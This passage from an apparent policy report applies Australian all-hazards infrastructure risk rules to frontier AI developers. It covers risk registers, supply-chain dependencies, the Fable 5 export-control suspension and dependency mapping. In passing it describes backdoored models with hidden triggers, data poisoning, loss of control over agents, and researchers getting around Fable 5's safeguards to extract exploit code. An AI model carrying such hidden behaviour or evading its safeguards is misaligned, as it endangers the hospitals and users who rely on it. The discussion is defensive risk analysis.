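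A frontier developer could usefully combine the three approaches. The Australian hazard groups make it harder to overlook a type of risk, the CER Directive requires companies to consider who depends on them, and NIS2 makes named managers responsible. All three treat the asset as exposed to hazards, but an AI model can also be the source of one.

### Functions, assets and people

A developer that supplies hospitals could begin with the four properties that the Australian rules protect. Availability means the model responds when a hospital uses it. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the model, and reliability means its answers stay accurate. Confidentiality covers the model's weights and the patients' records. A frontier developer should add a fifth property, control, which means staff can see what the model is doing and stop it.

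Each function depends on particular assets. Answering a hospital's request requires a working copy of the weights, chips, electricity, cooling and a network connection. Keeping the answers accurate requires test questions, logs and an earlier version of the model that staff can restore. The developer should list the assets for each function separately, because a site with spare chips but no recent copy of the safeguards could bring the service back in an unsafe state.

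The list of critical workers may be the most revealing part of the assessment. If only two engineers know how to restore an earlier version of the model, a flu outbreak that keeps both off work is a hazard to the hospitals that use the model. The developer should also list everyone who can copy the weights or change the model that customers use, including contractors and the cloud supplier's staff.

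### Hazards, including those specific to AI

An assessor can start with the five conventional hazard groups, which can turn up mundane problems such as a former engineer's password that still opens the training system. But these groups alone would miss several important hazards. Slay (2026), in *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, reports that the SOCI Act does not explicitly address AI risks such as data poisoning and dependence on AI services abroad. Global Shield Australia lists four hazards that AI companies' risk management programs should cover: poisoned training data, hidden behaviour, stolen weights and loss of control. The assessment should also cover legal orders.

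**Poisoned data** is partly a supply chain hazard, and the Australian rules already cover interference with a supply chain. But the damage may appear years after the data is delivered, so the developer needs a record of which data each version of its model was trained on. Without that record, it won't know which backup is safe.

**Hidden behaviour** means an instruction or function inside the model that stays dormant until a particular condition occurs. For example, a model might summarise notes correctly except when they contain a certain phrase. It could pass 10,000 ordinary tests if none of them included that phrase, so the assessor should still record the likelihood of hidden behaviour as unknown rather than low.

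Stealing a model's weights causes no outage, but the developer can't undo the theft. The developer should therefore spend a larger share of its budget for this risk on prevention than it would for a flood, from which it can recover.

**Loss of control** resembles a personnel hazard more than a technical fault. The Australian rules let workers access critical components only after a suitability check, and a developer could similarly ask what an AI agent can access, whose credentials it holds, and who approved its access. But unlike an employee, an agent may run as thousands of copies, all with the same fault.

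**Legal orders**, such as those the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow, can force a developer to withdraw a model even when its hardware is working. Spare data centres would not help, because an order would apply to every copy the developer runs. Australia's stronger rules come close to covering this hazard from the customer's side, since they require an operator to consider the foreign laws and sanctions that affect its major suppliers. The developer would also have to consider orders against itself.

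### A worked risk register

A risk register lists each event with its estimated likelihood and consequences. The developer multiplies the chance of an event in a given year by the hours of outage it would cause, which gives the expected loss per year. In an invented example, a cooling failure with a 5 per cent chance and a 240-hour outage has an expected loss of 0.05 × 240 = 12 hours a year.

| Event (all figures invented) | Chance per year | Hours of outage | Expected hours lost per year |
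|---|---|---|---|
| A legal order withdraws the model | 10% | 432 | 43.2 |
| Cooling fails at the main data centre | 5% | 240 | 12.0 |
| A flood closes the main data centre | 0.5% | 1,440 | 7.2 |
| A faulty update stops the service | 50% | 9 | 4.5 |
| The cloud supplier's network fails | 20% | 12 | 2.4 |
| An employee sabotages the service | 1% | 96 | 1.0 |
| The model gives wrong doses unnoticed | 20% | 0 | 0 |
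| An intruder copies the weights | 3% | 0 | 0 |

The legal order ranks first by a wide margin, although a company that thinks of resilience as an engineering problem might leave it out. It would rank below the cooling failure only if its yearly chance were less than 2.8 per cent (12 ÷ 432), so an assessor who can't say whether the chance is 5 or 15 per cent can still say that the order deserves attention.

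#### Combined and cascading events

The register treats each event separately, which can make a backup look more reliable than it is. Suppose the developer opens a second data centre that also has a 5 per cent chance of a cooling failure each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sites fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the chance that they fail at the same moment is lower still. But if both sites are in the same city, a single heatwave might disable them together. If the chance of such a heatwave is 4 per cent a year, the risk of losing both sites at once is at least 16 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

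Hazards can also trigger each other. Mellis and Masila give the example of a cyberattack that opens a site's gates to intruders. At a data centre, the intruders might then copy the weights. Australia's stronger rules require operators to consider how every other kind of hazard could affect physical security. A developer should also consider how physical hazards could affect cybersecurity, since a break-in can become a cyber incident.

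Failures that spread beyond the company are harder to assess. The Department of Home Affairs warns that a compromise in one part of a network can spread rapidly across several sectors. The developer knows how many hospitals buy its service, but not how many of those hospitals' other suppliers use the same model. It can at least ask its largest customers what they would do without the service, as the CER Directive's test of two-way dependence implies.

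#### The longest tolerable interruption

The March 2026 draft of Australia's stronger rules defined a "maximum tolerable outage" as the longest time a system could be unavailable without disrupting the asset's continuing availability. The final rules use the term "maximum acceptable outage". The people who need the service should determine this limit, not the developer's expected repair time.

Suppose the hospitals can manage on paper for 24 hours. Four of the events in the register would last longer: the legal order, the cooling failure, the flood and the sabotage. If they are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 16 per cent. The faulty update is much more frequent but would last no more than 24 hours. It would still inconvenience the hospitals, and the developer should fix it, but it doesn't threaten patients in the same way.

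A single limit will not suit every customer. A shop might tolerate a week without its chatbot, while a hospital that uses the model to screen emergency patients might tolerate an hour. The developer could restore the hospitals first if it has planned how to separate their traffic from everyone else's.

#### Measures, tests and revision

The developer can use these figures to compare different measures. A spare cooling system that cut the outage from 240 hours to 48 would save 9.6 expected hours a year. An arrangement that let hospitals switch to another company's model within 24 hours of a legal order would save them 40.8.

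The second measure is better for the hospitals but less attractive to the developer, which would still lose 432 hours of revenue and might lose the customers permanently. A developer that counts only its own losses can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still choose the wrong protection, which is the main reason not to leave the assessment entirely to the company.

The developer then runs tests to replace its guesses with measurements. It could switch off its main site at a quiet hour, restore an old version of the model, or rehearse the first day of a legal order with its lawyers and largest customers. If an exercise shows that moving to another site would take 400 hours rather than 240, the expected loss from a cooling failure rises from 12 hours to 20.

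The Department of Home Affairs has proposed that companies review their programs at least every 24 months, and sooner after events such as a serious cyber incident or a major change of supplier. Two years is too long for a frontier developer, which may replace its model several times in that period. The developer should also review its program for each new model and after any incident at another developer that could have happened at its own company.

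### Where the ranking fails

The two events at the bottom of the register score zero because neither interrupts the service, but wrong doses could kill patients and stolen weights could help an attacker for years. Ranking by outage hours therefore works only for failures that stop a service.

The assessment should measure wrong outputs separately. Suppose hospitals request 50,000 summaries a day and a bad update makes one in 1,000 wrong. That is 50 wrong summaries a day, or 200 if nobody notices for four days. If the yearly chance of such an update is 20 per cent, the expected number is 40 a year. It would be 400 if the error lasted 40 days. The time to detection therefore matters more than the time to repair, and a daily test that caught the error within a day would reduce the expected number to 10. The same test could easily miss hidden behaviour.

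Expected downtime can also understate the importance of rare disasters. Suppose a severe solar storm has a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of stopping the service for a year, or 8,760 hours. Its expected downtime is 4.4 hours a year, slightly less than that of the faulty update, so the year-long outage ranks below the nine-hour one. But hospitals can absorb many short outages, while a year-long one could force them to rebuild their systems around something else.

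Nobody can estimate such a small chance accurately either. If the true figure were 0.5 per cent, the storm would account for 44 hours a year and move to the top of the table. A company shouldn't base its spending on a ranking that one uncertain number can change this much.

Britain's National Risk Register avoids part of the problem. According to Global Shield Australia, the register assesses the likelihood and impact of each risk, including in reasonable worst-case scenarios, and plots them on a matrix. A rare disaster stays visible on the matrix because its impact isn't multiplied by its low likelihood. A developer could do the same, and keep a short list of events it must be able to survive or prevent, however unlikely they seem. The expected-hours calculation would still be useful for ordinary outages, where the company has enough experience to estimate the figures.

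### Comparison with developers' safety frameworks

Large frontier developers already publish one kind of risk assessment. California's SB 53 requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These frameworks usually use thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for instance, OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and a model that reaches a set level needs stronger safeguards.

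Thresholds suit rare disasters better than a risk register does. A developer tests whether the model could materially help an attacker and, if so, adds the safeguards, without having to decide whether the yearly chance of a biological attack is 0.01 or 0.1 per cent. The frameworks also cover harm to people who have never used the model. An all-hazards assessment borrowed directly from infrastructure law could miss such harm, because a service can help a terrorist while running as its operator intended.

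The safety frameworks, in turn, leave out much of what hospitals would worry about. A flood, a cloud supplier's bankruptcy or a court order does not make a model more capable of helping an attacker, so it crosses no capability threshold. Slightly wrong doses would do too little harm to count as catastrophic, even if they affected thousands of patients. The two approaches overlap mainly on stolen weights and loss of control, but for different reasons. If weights were stolen, a safety team would worry about what the thief could do with the model, while an infrastructure regulator would also ask whether the intruder had damaged the service.

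Safety and continuity can also conflict. If a developer discovers that a model has a dangerous capability, its safety framework may require it to restrict or withdraw the model at once. For the hospitals, that is an outage like any other. A developer with only a safety framework may not have planned for this outage, while one with only a continuity plan may be too reluctant to withdraw the model. Companies should plan for safety withdrawals, for example by keeping an older and less capable model ready for essential customers. The register should list "the developer withdraws the model itself" alongside the legal order, with its own likelihood.

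Joining the two assessments would be simpler than running them separately. The same team could keep one list of hazards, use thresholds for catastrophic ones and estimated losses for ordinary ones, and give senior managers both results. Urgent outages could draw attention away from unlikely catastrophes, so the thresholds should remain binding whatever the list shows.

### What the Australian review found

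For several years, Australia has required companies to assess all hazards, and Jill Slay's independent review is the best available evidence on how well this works. The review ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and drew on 50 written submissions, 89 survey respondents and roundtables with more than 600 participants. Those consulted said the SOCI Act had made boards more aware of their vulnerabilities and given different sectors a common language for risk.

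According to the Department of Home Affairs, 55.6 per cent of survey respondents also reported overlap with other frameworks, such as financial regulation and privacy law. More than half found their obligations unclear. Slay concludes that the law needs major change, and adds that most of the respondents immersed in compliance lacked an "emotional connection" to protecting Australia.

These findings are opinions, many from people whose companies bear the cost of complying, and they don't measure how many disruptions the programs prevented. None concerns an assessment of a frontier developer. But the government's Office of Impact Analysis (2026) similarly reports that companies vary in how well they carry out the baseline rules, have limited visibility of their critical supply chains, and lack a structured way to assess emerging risks. The last two weaknesses would matter more in frontier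 AI than in most industries.

#### Overlap

A frontier developer would face a lot of duplication. For example, it might describe the security of its model weights in a Californian safety framework, a European one and an Australian risk management program, each with a different deadline. The Department of Home Affairs proposes to exempt companies from particular duties where another enforceable framework achieves a substantially equivalent result. Exemptions could be partial and come with conditions.

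This would work well for AI. If the law behind a developer's existing safety framework were strict enough, a regulator could accept that framework for stolen weights and loss of control, and ask for new work only on suppliers, buildings, staff and continuity. Exempting developers from the whole assessment would be a mistake, because their safety frameworks barely cover ordinary disruption.

#### Self-attestation and external assurance

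The other major complaint is that Australian boards mostly vouch for their own risk management programs. Slay's review described this as weak assurance by itself and found strong support for using outside experts. The problem would probably be worse at a frontier developer, because few outsiders understand its systems well enough to notice a bad estimate.

The department has proposed an independent review of each program at least every three years, at the company's expense. The reviewer would check that the program is documented and works in practice, and would report to the board and the regulator. If the review found material deficiencies, the company would have to submit a plan to fix them. Lower-risk companies could use internal auditors who had no part in designing or running the program.

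A frontier developer should not qualify for the internal option. Three years is also too long between reviews, for the same reason that 24 months is too long between revisions. A full external review every year, with a shorter check before each major model release, would be better.

Suitable reviewers may be hard to find. Slay suggests people with chartered cyber engineering qualifications, or operators with vocational training in the Act. Either might be competent to inspect a data centre's access controls, but neither qualification shows that someone can judge whether a model contains hidden behaviour. A developer would need a mixed team, and the department already expects assurance to be scarce and expensive for smaller companies. Because there are few frontier developers, a small number of well-paid teams might be enough. But each team would then depend on very few clients for its income,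 so the department's suggested limits on reviewers' commercial ties to the companies they check would be very important.

Stricter enforcement could make companies less candid in their assessments. The regulator cannot use a company's annual compliance report as evidence when it seeks civil penalties, and the department wants to remove this restriction. The department also proposes raising the maximum penalty for core risk management duties from 200 to 500 penalty units, the standard measure for Australian fines. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence will describe its weaknesses more cautiously. Penalties should apply to false or missing assessments, not to candid ones that admit a serious risk.

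### A national assessment

Even an excellent assessment by one developer could not show how much of the country depends on that developer. Global Shield Australia proposes a national assessment every three years to fill this gap. Under its draft clause, the head of the Department of Home Affairs would have to identify hazards that could significantly disrupt critical services, estimate their likelihood and impact, and consider how sectors and supply chains depend on each other, including those abroad. The minister would table the result in Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it.

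The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre already publishes an annual review that ranks some risks by plausibility and damage, but no law requires it to do so or to look ahead. Britain's register is more detailed, with 89 risks in nine themes. The CER Directive goes further by requiring critical organisations to take their government's national risk assessment into account in their own assessments. Australia could create a similar link through another of the department's proposals, which would let the government name published risk material that companies must consider. Companies would have to record their response but would not have to follow the advice.

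For a frontier developer, the greatest benefit would be better estimates of how likely each hazard is. A single company has little basis for estimating the chance of a heatwave that disables two data centres or a government order that withdraws a model. If every company used the same published estimate, regulators could at least compare their plans. But an error in that estimate could affect every plan, so companies should be free to use a different one if they explain why.

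Global Shield Australia wants the assessment to draw on companies' risk management programs, but a foreign developer that the SOCI Act doesn't cover has no program to contribute. The government would instead have to ask hospitals, banks and power companies to name in their own programs the AI models they use. The baseline rules already include a check on whether a program lists the company's major suppliers, but they define a major supplier as one with significant influence over the asset's security. A company could therefore leave out a model that it relies on every day but does not regard as a security matter.

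## What do frontier developers depend on for compute, data and models?

A hospital that names its AI model in its risk program has identified only its direct supplier. The model's developer relies on other suppliers for compute, data and other models, and those suppliers have their own suppliers. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the redundancy and modularity that help other industries isolate and correct failures. How much this matters varies a lot by input.

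### Compute

The compute chain begins with the machines that make chips. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places ASML, TSMC, NVIDIA and AMD furthest upstream. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses it to manufacture processors that NVIDIA and AMD design. The processors also need fast memory chips, made in other factories, and a data centre with power, cooling and a network connection. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent this computing capacity to developers, although some developers also own data centres.

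The supply chain has the fewest suppliers near its start. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the fast memory. A developer that buys from both NVIDIA and AMD to avoid relying on one supplier still relies on TSMC and ASML for both companies' chips. Developers have more choice further down the chain, but still not much. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues describe the big cloud companies as indispensable because nearly all AI deployments use them for computing, storage and networking.

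The time needed to switch suppliers follows the same pattern. A new chip factory takes years to build. If another cloud has spare capacity, moving a model there might take weeks or months, because engineers have to adapt the software to different chips and test it again.

Failures at the far end of the chain take effect slowly, however. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, chips already in data centres would keep working and a hospital would notice nothing. The developer would be affected months later, when it wanted more chips for its next model or needed to replace broken ones. A failure at the near end takes effect immediately. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged buildings that customers were using at the time.

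Developers can also lose access to compute for commercial reasons, and their suppliers are sometimes competitors. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centre capacity, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, which cites TechCrunch. SpaceX now owns xAI, whose Grok chatbot competes with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's exposure depends on how much notice SpaceX would have to give before withdrawing the capacity and how quickly Anthropic could replace it. Anthropic has some protection because SpaceX would lose a very large customer.

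### Data

Developers used to get much of their data for free. Researchers published open collections such as ImageNet, a set of labelled images, and services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let them pay strangers to label more. Developers now combine at least four sources: text and images collected from the web, material licensed from publishers and other owners, work by paid annotators, and records of how people use their products. Contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor supply annotators or data.

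Concentration is harder to judge for data than for chips, because the number of suppliers matters less than whether one of them has data nobody else can offer. Anyone can collect public web pages, but only the owner of a social network has all of its posts, and only a hospital has its patients' records. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues note that ownership and licensing are increasingly contested, especially for users' posts and medical data.

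Losing a data supplier rarely affects a model that is already running, because training has finished with the data by then. If a publisher ends its licence, the developer may have to leave that publisher's material out of its next model. If an annotation contractor closes, the developer has to find another, explain the task to new people and check their work, which could take weeks for simple labels and months for specialists such as doctors. (A court could in principle order a developer to stop using a model trained on disputed data, but that would be a legal failure and could stop the service at once.)

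Contamination is the more serious danger, because it can go unnoticed through several models. A contractor that works for several developers could pass the same bad labels to all of them. A break-in there could also reveal what each developer was training its models to do.

Some data dependencies exist without a contract. Hopkins and colleagues describe a loop in which a company uses a language model to write articles, and a developer then collects those articles from the web to train the model's next version. A developer may also be training on text that a competitor's model wrote, including its errors, even if it has never bought anything from that competitor. It can't easily find out, because different models can produce the same sentence. Watermarks that identify which model wrote a text might help, but Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues regard watermarking as an open problem.

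User data can also help developers protect their models against misuse. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy has real downsides for its relationships with customers. If enough of them refused, the model would still run, but Anthropic would see less of what attackers were doing with it.

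### Models and the software around them

A frontier developer trains its own main model, but a single service can involve several models. For example, while someone uses Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and answer for signs of a cyberattack. If a classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. These models are all Anthropic's own, but the service still depends on each of them. If the classifiers failed, Anthropic would have to choose between suspending Fable 5 and running it without one of its main safeguards.

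Developers also use models to write training examples and to grade other models' answers. Losing a grader would delay training but would not immediately affect customers. A biased grader would be worse, because the developer might train the same bias into its next model.

Companies further downstream usually start from someone else's model, and the supplier's control over it depends largely on how they get it. With an open-weight model, they download the weights and run them on their own or rented computers. The supplier can stop publishing updates but can't take the copy back. With a hosted model, the supplier runs it and customers send requests over the internet, so the supplier can change or withdraw it at any time. An update meant as an improvement may break a product built on the old version. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the downstream company may be unable to fix the problem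 on its own side and would then have to find another supplier.

A handful of well-funded organisations make the most capable models, according to Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues. They add that companies build their products around the quirks of one model, which makes switching to another expensive. Changing the model's name in a program may take an hour, but testing a hospital's dosing software after the change could take months.

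Developers also depend on software packages, hosting platforms, and services for labelling, fine-tuning and monitoring. The big cloud companies supply many of these too, so a developer that buys them separately may still see its cloud, monitoring and data tools fail together. Packages and platforms are usually easy to replace, since a developer can keep its own copies of the files it needs, so the greater risk is that someone tampers with them. In July 2025, the official version of Amazon's coding assistant went out with malicious instructions in it. A year later, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform from which many companies download their models. An intruder who altered a popular model there could have affected everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

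### The Fable 5 suspension

A major loss of a model in 2026 involved no technical failure. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

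Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

#### The legal basis

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department relied on its powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

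The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 applied export controls in two new ways. It treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and it treated remote use of the model as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands, and Fable 5's customers only sent requests and received answers. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked the power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

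The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. It objects that the order applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

#### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether any of this was necessary. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

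Officials complained at least as much about the company's attitude. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's response to the concerns had led to the controls. Another official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a company can handle even a minor flaw badly. Outsiders have little basis for judging the dispute, because most public technical evidence comes from Anthropic and the government did not disclose a specific threat.

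For customers, it made no difference who was right. A hospital can ask its supplier about spare generators, but it could not have predicted this dispute from the answers.

#### Restoration

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. The outage was close to the 18 days listed for a legal order in the invented risk register. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

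The service was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Customers that had tested their software on the original Fable 5 had reason to test it again.

Foreign governments waited longer for Mythos 5. Australian security agencies had gained access to a preview of Mythos only two weeks before the order, and they were still without it in early July, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI*. The department lifted the licence requirement in return for Anthropic agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, but it kept the right to bring the requirement back.

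#### What would have helped customers

An older Anthropic model would have helped companies affected by the legal order, but a second cloud provider would not have. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every internal tool that calls the suspended models and check where its requests go if its first-choice model is unavailable. It warns especially about software that automatically adopts a supplier's newest model. Such software would have switched to Fable 5 on or soon after 9 June and lost access to it on 12 June, perhaps without anyone at the company deciding to use it.

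A model from another American developer would also have worked on this occasion. But an Australian hospital that contracts with two American developers does not have fully independent suppliers, because the same government could issue the same order to both. On 26 June, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. The most secure fallback against a foreign order is an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers, though it would probably be less capable, and someone at the hospital would have to maintain it.

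The suspension probably did less damage than its length suggests. Fable 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and Opus 4.8 was still available. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much more disruptive.

The Atlantic Council's article proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, including a notice period and a way to appeal. The government would also need a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this suspension. The notice period would matter most to customers, since even three days would have let a hospital switch to another model before losing access to the old one. The government would sometimes have good reason to refuse notice, because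 an attacker could also use those three days.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models, including OpenAI's. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

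OpenAI could do this because its contract let it cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of having broken an earlier contract, and noted that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, and said it would not provide Cursor with future models.

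OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive, since it sells a competing tool called Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". It also noted that programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. The plan would therefore have made OpenAI's models less convenient to use in Cursor without removing them completely.

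The cut-off never happened. When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended access without setting a new one. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal includes OpenAI's most advanced models and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price, and OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch speculates that OpenAI wanted the revenue before a stock market listing, and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a data centre customer.

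Cursor's users kept everything they were already using, but for three months they did not know whether they would. Some may have switched tools or paid for a second one as a precaution, which a record of outages would not show.

Cursor's contract gave it 76 days to prepare, whereas Anthropic's customers had a few hours at most. A company that builds on someone else's model can negotiate a longer notice period and ask what happens if either side changes owner. It can't negotiate the terms of an export-control order, but it can ask its supplier to keep an older model ready.

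### Losses that stop a service and losses that delay the next model

The table sorts the main inputs by what a customer would notice on the first day. The replacement times are rough estimates, except the one for the Fable 5 suspension.

| Input lost | Effect on the running service | Effect on the next model | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling or network at a data centre | Stops, unless another site has room | Training there stops | Hours to months |
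| Cloud provider | Stops, unless another provider has room | Training there stops | Weeks or months |
| Legal permission to offer the model | Stops at every site | May be unable to go on sale | Up to the government; 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Another company's hosted model | Products built on it stop | Work that uses it as a grader or data source stops | An hour to switch, up to months to test |
| Safety classifiers | Stops, or runs with weaker safeguards | Little | Hours, if the developer has a sound copy |
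| Processors, memory and chip-making machines | None at first | Delay | Months for chips, years for a new factory |
| Licensed data or annotators | None | Delay, or a weaker model | Weeks or months |
| Software packages and hosting platforms | Usually none, if the developer has its own copies | Short delay | Hours or days |

The two groups affect each other. A developer that loses a data centre might move chips from training to keep its customers' service running, which can delay its next model by weeks. A long chip shortage would eventually affect customers too, as old chips broke and demand grew.

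Contaminated inputs fit neither group, because a poisoned dataset or an altered software package doesn't interrupt the service or delay the next model. For a hospital that relies on the model's answers, this may be the most harmful kind of failure.

A developer has to prepare in advance for losses that stop a service at once, by arranging a second site, a tested alternative model or a notice period in a contract. It has longer to react if it loses a supplier of chips or annotators. It can hold spare chips and contract with more than one annotation company, and if those measures fail, it can keep selling its current model while it looks for another supplier.

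## How can dependencies be mapped across providers?

Each company knows its own contracts but little about its suppliers' suppliers. A map of dependencies puts together what different companies know separately.

Cen and colleagues released a large public map of the AI industry in November 2026. They built it from news articles, press releases and company blogs, so it covers thousands of organisations but few private contracts. Governments could get better information by requiring companies to report their suppliers, as the EU already does in finance.

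### Organisations or components

The map is a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is a set of nodes and E is a set of edges, or arrows between them. An arrow from u to v means that u supplies something v needs. The descendants of u are all the nodes reachable by following arrows from u.

The nodes in a dependency map can be organisations, as in Cen and colleagues' map, or components, as in Hopkins and colleagues' example of a hiring product. In that example, a tool that reads scanned documents feeds a text extraction tool, which feeds a model that predicts how good a candidate is, which feeds the product. A component map would show four nodes, but an organisational map would show one if the same company made all four. An organisational map is better for tracing the effects of a bankruptcy or a legal order, while a component map is better for tracing a bad dataset or a faulty update.

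Most companies can draw only a small part of either map. Hopkins and colleagues use m for the number of steps up the chain a company can see. A company with m = 1 knows only its direct suppliers. It might fine-tune a model on a dataset without knowing that the model's maker had already trained it on some of the same records. The fine-tuned model could be overconfident about those records, and the company would have no reason to check for this.

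The arrows in a dependency map can also form loops, so that neither of two companies is simply upstream of the other. For example, ASML, whose machines print chips, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in 2025, and the two companies agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and operations.

### What the standard measures show

An invented network of 17 organisations shows how the measures differ. One chip factory supplies two chip designers. Each designer supplies one cloud company, each cloud company hosts one developer's model, and each model serves five hospitals.

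The simplest measure is the number of links an organisation has, which mathematicians call its degree. Another, betweenness, measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair s and t, the analyst takes the share of shortest routes from s to t that pass through v, then adds up the shares:

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t through v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ is a number of shortest routes. The invented network has at most one route between any pair, so B(v) is the number of pairs whose route passes through v. The analyst can also count each organisation's descendants, or remove an organisation from the network and see which others lose their supply.

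| Organisation | Links | Routes that pass through it | Descendants | Hospitals that lose supply without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 2 | 0 | 16 | 10, after some months |
| Each chip designer | 2 | 7 | 7 | 5, after some months |
| Each cloud company | 2 | 12 | 6 | 5, at once |
| Each model developer | 6 | 15 | 5 | 5, at once |

The developers have the most links and the highest betweenness. The factory scores zero on betweenness because it has no supplier in the network, so no route can pass through it, yet all ten hospitals ultimately depend on it. It is also a cut node, so removing it splits the network into disconnected parts. Counting descendants or removing nodes identifies the factory, but neither method shows that hospitals would notice its loss much later than the loss of a cloud company, so someone has to add that information to the map.

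Counting links can be misleading because it doesn't show how easily a supplier can be replaced. Suppose every hospital tests the other developer's model and can switch to it within a day. Each developer now has 11 links instead of 6 and looks more important, even though losing it would no longer leave any hospital without a model for more than a day. A useful map would record a replacement time for each link. An analyst could then remove a supplier from the map and see who would still be without a service after a day, a week or a month.

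Market concentration describes a whole layer of the network. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If two cloud companies have half the market each, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its reciprocal, 1/HHI, is 2, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. If one company has 90 per cent and the other 10, the index rises to 0.82 and the reciprocal falls to 1.2. But the index does not measure whether the companies have shared suppliers. The two clouds in the invented network could split their market evenly and still both depend on one factory.

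### A map built from public documents

Cen and colleagues started with 36 major model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. For each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". It collected up to 60 results per name per month, including duplicates. Some searches covered the whole web, and others only TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance.

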